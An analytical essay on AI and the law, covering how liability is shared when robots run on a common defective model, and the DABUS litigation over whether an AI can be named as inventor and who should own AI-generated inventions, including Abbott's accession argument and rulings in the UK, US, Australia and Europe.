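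If all ten robots run on the same model, a defect could make each of them do €1 million of damage. The victims would then be owed €10 million and collect €2 million. Zucca argues that the model's developer should in that case bear nearly all of the loss that the companies using the model can't pay. If nobody can observe how much safety work the developer does, it should bear the full harm its defects cause. He compares this with the rule for securitised loans, which sets the minimum share of retained risk at only 5 percent.

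Zucca doesn't rule out personhood. He thinks limited liability for AI entities could work if the law added together the liabilities of entities under common control, and if developers were liable for defects in their models and held enough capital to pay. These conditions would remove much of what makes a separate electronic person attractive to an owner, which supports Abbott's view that the status isn't worth creating.

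But the shared defect is also a problem for Abbott's scheme. The Responsible Person may be a small firm that builds robots around a model trained by a much larger company. The firm could go bankrupt after the first few claims. Unless the developer were also liable, the remaining victims would go unpaid, and the company best placed to fix the model would have little financial reason to do so.

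## If an AI can be an inventor, who should own the invention?

In the autumn of 2018 Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, filed two patent applications in Britain. One was for a food container with a fractal shape, whose pattern repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The other was for a light that flashes to attract attention in an emergency. Thaler stated that he was not the inventor. In July 2019 he named his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor and claimed the patents "by ownership of the creativity machine DABUS". Abbott's team eventually sought patents on the same inventions in 18 jurisdictions.

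In a filing that the High Court quoted in *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2025), Thaler described how DABUS had made the inventions. He said that he had trained it only in general knowledge of the field, that he had not built it to solve any particular problem, and that DABUS itself had recognised the results as new and important. The UK Supreme Court noted in December 2023 that nobody had investigated whether his account was true. It added that the case might well have gone differently if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and called DABUS a sophisticated tool. The British rulings therefore settle what the law allows when a machine invents alone, but do not establish that DABUS did so.

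### Reasons for naming the AI

An applicant can easily get a patent on an AI-generated invention by naming a human as the inventor, because patent offices generally believe what applicants tell them about inventorship. According to Abbott, some of the earliest people to seek patents on such inventions said their attorneys had advised them to list themselves.

In comments to the US Patent and Trademark Office, Abbott (2019) argued that patent applications should name an AI as the inventor when it did the inventing. The benefits he described all go to people or companies. He said that naming the AI would discourage applicants from misleading the patent office, acknowledge the AI's developers and make it easier to establish who owns the patent. He thought it most important to stop people taking credit they hadn't earned. False credit "would not be unfair to a machine", he wrote, but it would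 diminish the achievements of people who invent without one.

The argument depends on some inventions having no human inventor. Abbott accepts that a person can qualify as an inventor by framing the problem inventively or by using skill to pick the best of many outputs. But someone who simply asks a colleague to solve a problem doesn't usually become the inventor of the solution, and he thinks the same should apply to someone who simply asks an AI. In his view, a programmer who gives an AI general problem-solving ability is like an inventor's teacher or parent.

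That leaves the person who first notices what the AI has produced. In *I Think, Therefore I Invent*, the law review article in which he set out his case, Abbott (2016) imagined somebody telling an AI to design a phone battery that lasts twice as long, and the AI producing a finished report with diagrams. If noticing the invention were enough, the inventor could be an intern or a visitor to the house who happened to read the report first.

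The mental part of conception seems to exclude a machine with no mind. Abbott replies that courts in the 1940s asked whether an invention showed a "flash of creative genius", and that Congress abolished this test in 1952 because it wanted patents to depend on the invention, not on how the inventor thought of it. He would treat AI in the same way, so he doesn't need to show that DABUS thinks.

### The calf and the 3D printer

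Abbott would give the patent directly to the AI's owner, because an AI isn't an employee and can't sign a patent over to a company as a human inventor can.

Abbott bases the AI owner's claim to its inventions on accession, the rule that what your property produces is yours. He told the Senate that since Roman times the owner of a tree has owned its fruit and the owner of a cow its calf. Today the owner of a 3D printer owns the objects it prints. He sees no reason to treat an invention differently because it is intangible. In an interview for IPWatchdog's *Professor Ryan Abbott on Why Patent Law Should Recognize AI Inventors* (2022), he conceded that no statute gives a machine's owner the inventions it makes. He said only that such ownership was consistent with common law rules of property.

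The rule would be a default that applies only if the parties haven't agreed on who owns the invention. The 2016 article compares the AI's owner with its user and its developer as possible default owners.

Abbott argues against giving ownership to the user, using the example of Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. IBM let outside developers use Watson while keeping ownership of it. Abbott argues that if users owned every invention, IBM might restrict access, and fewer inventions would result. Owning the inventions would instead make IBM want as many people as possible to use Watson, and a user who wanted the patents could pay extra for them.

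Abbott argues against giving ownership to the developer because a company would struggle to keep track of what its machines invent after it has sold them. Giving inventions to the buyer also rewards the developer indirectly, because people will pay more for a machine whose inventions they can keep. Abbott admits that this can look unfair when the buyer does almost nothing, as in the film *Her*, where a writer buys an AI that arranges his old writings into a book and sends it to a publisher. A developer who wanted to keep such rights could charge more or license the AI instead of selling it.

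Nobody has to own an AI's inventions. Abbott cites Ralph Clifford, a law professor who argued that works that computers make autonomously should belong to the public unless the computers become conscious and can respond to the incentives that copyright offers. Abbott replies that the incentives influence the people who build and use the machines. He concedes that developers have other motives, such as curiosity and reputation, and that it is hard to know whether patents do more good than harm. If AI companies would build inventive systems anyway, the case for private ownership is much weaker.

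### A hospital that rents its AI

Suppose a hospital pays to use a model that runs on an AI company's computers. A pharmacist contributes only the question of how to treat a resistant infection with existing drugs, and the model suggests a new combination that works.

Under Abbott's default, the AI company would own the invention, because the hospital is in the same position as a user of Watson. The 2016 article states that a developer who licenses an AI remains its owner. Abbott rejected a rule that favours developers, but his own rule has the same result when developers rent out their models instead of selling them.

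Accession doesn't clearly support the company here. Roman law also recognised usufruct, a right to use somebody else's property and keep what it produces, so a person with a usufruct over a herd could keep the calves. A hospital with a subscription has less control over the model than that person had over the herd. But Roman law sometimes gave the produce to the user instead of the owner, so Abbott needs his argument about incentives to choose between them.

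In practice, the contract will often decide who owns the invention. For example, OpenAI's terms of use in 2024 assigned to users whatever rights the company had in the output. On terms like these, the hospital would own the invention even under Abbott's default. OpenAI gave up these rights and still kept its models available to the public, which is weak evidence against Abbott's fear that companies would restrict access. The evidence is weak because American law gave OpenAI no patent rights in AI-generated inventions to lose. If Congress adopted Abbott's reform, those rights could become valuable, and AI companies might rewrite their terms to keep them. A large hospital could negotiate the new terms, but a small clinic would probably have to accept them.

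The hospital could instead download a model and run it on its own machines. This may not make the hospital the invention's owner either, because Abbott generally uses "owner" to mean the owner of the software, not the hardware. A developer that licenses its model for download might still own the invention. If the software has no owner, as may happen with some open-source systems, Abbott would give the invention to the user or to the public. He acknowledges that a software owner can be hard to identify.

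British copyright law has a different rule for computer-generated works that have no human author. Since 1988, it has treated whoever made "the arrangements necessary" for creating the work as its author. For an AI-generated report, that could be the hospital that requested it or the company that built and ran the model.

### Would a few companies own most inventions?

Abbott expected from the start that his rule would concentrate patents among large companies. In the 2016 article he imagined Watson working out the structure of every possible antibody and then matching them to cancers, so that IBM could in effect patent the cure for cancer. He thought society should accept this because it would get the cure, and IBM's monopoly would end after twenty years. If IBM charged too much or supplied too little, a government could issue compulsory licences, which let others make a patented product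 without the owner's consent.

He gave much the same answer to The Breaker in 2025, with Google in place of IBM. Even if Google's AI outperformed people and Google could patent everything, he said, "we as a society would still get the cure for cancer".

This is persuasive if nobody else would have found the cure. But suppose two other companies have similar models and would have found it a few months later. The public then gets the cure slightly sooner and may pay monopoly prices for twenty years.

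Abbott answers this case better in his work on obviousness. A patent office refuses to patent an invention that an average worker in the field would find obvious. Abbott argues that once researchers routinely use inventive AI, the office should ask what such an AI would find obvious, perhaps by testing whether a standard model can easily reproduce the invention. If the rival models could, nobody would get the patent. The test would become harder to pass as AI improved, and Abbott accepts that patents might one day disappear. His ownership rule is much safer with this reform, but a company with a far better model than its rivals, or with data that nobody else has, could still collect a great many patents.

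### What the courts decided

Abbott needs a court or legislature to accept both that an AI can be an inventor and that its owner is entitled to the patent. Most rulings against Thaler concern the first point.

South Africa's patent office granted Thaler a patent in 2021 with DABUS as the inventor. The grant is a weak precedent because the office checked only whether the paperwork was in order. By June 2023, Saudi Arabia's patent office had also accepted DABUS as the inventor and Thaler as the applicant, according to Abbott's Senate testimony.

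Abbott's best result came in July 2021, when Justice Beach of the Federal Court of Australia held that an AI could be an inventor under the Australian Patents Act and that the AI's owner had the best claim to the patent. A larger bench of the same court reversed the decision in 2022, and Australia's highest court declined to hear the case.

In the United States, the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit ruled in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that an inventor must be a natural person. That defeated the application, so the court didn't need to decide whether owning DABUS would have entitled Thaler to the patent. Abbott, who was Thaler's lead counsel, complained to the Senate that the ruling had brought back the flash of genius test. He relied on the 1952 law, which says that how an invention was made shall not count against its patentability. The court read that sentence as applying only to obviousness,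 which is the more natural reading because, as Abbott acknowledges, the sentence appears in the section on obviousness.

Thaler also sought an American copyright for *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture made by another of his systems, the Creativity Machine. Abbott takes the same view of copyright as of patents, that the work should belong to the AI's owner and clearly not to the AI. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected the claim in March 2025 because the law requires a human author. Part of its reasoning was that a copyright belongs first to its author, and a machine can't own property. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court refused without comment to hear the case, as Bomboy (2026) reported in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. The refusal left the ruling in place but did not endorse its reasoning.

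The UK Supreme Court rejected both of Abbott's points. It held that the Patents Act 1977 allows only a natural person to be an inventor. It also held that Thaler could not have the patents simply because he owned DABUS, since the Act lists everyone who can receive a patent and the list does not include the owner of an inventive machine.

Thaler's lawyers, including Abbott, argued that Thaler owned DABUS's inventions because he owned DABUS, under the doctrine of accession, by which a farmer who owns a cow also owns its calf. The court answered that accession applies to new tangible property produced by existing tangible property. DABUS had produced ideas for devices and descriptions of how to make them, and the court found "no principled basis" for extending the doctrine to those.

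The distinction has a practical basis. Only one farmer can keep a particular calf, so the law must decide which one. But any number of people can use the same idea at once unless a patent stops them. Lawmakers therefore have to decide whether anyone should have the power to stop others from using an idea before deciding who should have it, and the calf example doesn't address that first decision.

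The court said it was only interpreting the 1977 Act, and it left open whether AI-generated inventions should be patentable. It did not reject Abbott's proposal as policy, and Parliament could still adopt both parts of his scheme.

Two days after losing, Thaler filed a new form that named himself as the inventor, but the accompanying documents still said that DABUS had conceived the inventions autonomously. Abbott argued the case for him at the High Court, which held in September 2025 that the claim was "obviously defective". The judge agreed that an applicant who had named himself and not mentioned the AI would probably have faced no objection. Six years earlier, Abbott had warned about this incentive to conceal an AI's role. The High Court refused permission to appeal in November 2025, but Thaler could still ask the Court of Appeal for it.

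Other European courts have been more willing to treat Thaler as the inventor. Germany's Federal Supreme Court decided in 2024 that he could name himself as inventor and add that he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention. In June 2025 a Swiss court held that he was an inventor because he had supplied the data and training and recognised the result as an invention. These rulings help people who want patents on work done with AI, but they credit a human, which Abbott wanted to avoid.

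In September 2026, *Mapping the global borderlines of AI-assisted inventions* (Singh, Sareen and Joshi) reported that patent law in the United States, the EU and India still required an inventor to be a natural person. In November, *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單*, from the Taiwanese news service 商傳媒, summarised an American law firm's warning that a court may cancel a patent if the records show that an AI conceived the invention. The US patent office now treats AI as a tool of human inventors, like laboratory equipment, but its guidance doesn't bind the courts. The hospital in the earlier example would risk losing its patent because its pharmacist only asked a question. The patent would be safer if the pharmacist had also used inventive skill to choose among the model's suggestions or test them.

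### Would an AI inventor have rights?

When the English Court of Appeal rejected Thaler's case in 2021, Lady Justice Laing wrote, "Only a person can have rights - a machine cannot" (quoted in AI Data & Analytics Network's *UK Decides AI Cannot Patent Inventions*). Her remark points to a difficulty for Abbott, because the 1977 Act gives an inventor the right to be named and makes the inventor the first person who can receive the patent. If DABUS were an inventor under that Act, it would seem to have rights.

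Abbott replies that listing an AI "is not a matter of providing rights to machines". Many human inventors don't own their patents either, and he wants the AI's name on the form to protect people from false claims of credit. His answer is a good one for a new law, because a legislature could require applicants to name the AI without giving it any right to be named, but it is less convincing as a reading of the existing Act.

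A new law might not need to call the AI an inventor. Under Abbott's rule the patent goes directly to the AI's owner, so the owner doesn't have to get any right from the AI. A box on the form to mark an invention as AI-generated would also prevent false credit, and the High Court judge suggested in 2025 that lawmakers might consider requiring such disclosure. Abbott told the Senate that he would rather have patents with no inventor listed, or with a human treated as the inventor, than have no patents on these inventions.

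Thaler, however, believes that DABUS is sentient, and he has called its exclusion "speciesism", meaning prejudice in favour of one's own species. Pinsent Masons' *High Court rejects new bid over Thaler's AI invention patent* gives the system's full name as "Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience". Abbott argued in 2016 that whether a computer is conscious should not affect inventorship, so he can represent Thaler without sharing this belief. But if DABUS were sentient, a false claim of credit might wrong it as well as human inventors, and Thaler's claim to everything it invents would be harder to defend.

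Abbott's article proposed that the computer's owner should own the patents, but some readers thought from the beginning that he wanted AI to own them. The Register's *AI software should be able to register its own patents* (2016) presented the article as a call for AI systems to file their own patents instead of their operators "stealing all the glory". Abbott had been dealing with this misunderstanding for three years by December 2019, when he wrote that he knew of nobody who seriously argued for AI ownership.

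Even so, Abbott's 2016 article cites a scholar who came close to arguing that computers should own patents. Colin Davies proposed in 2011 that British law should recognise a computer as an individual. In Abbott's summary, this would let people attribute authorship properly and settle the "respective claims" by contract. A computer would need some legal capacity to hold a claim or make a contract, even if it then signed the patent over to a human. Davies may not have wanted computers to keep their patents, but he seriously proposed a legal status that would let them own one.
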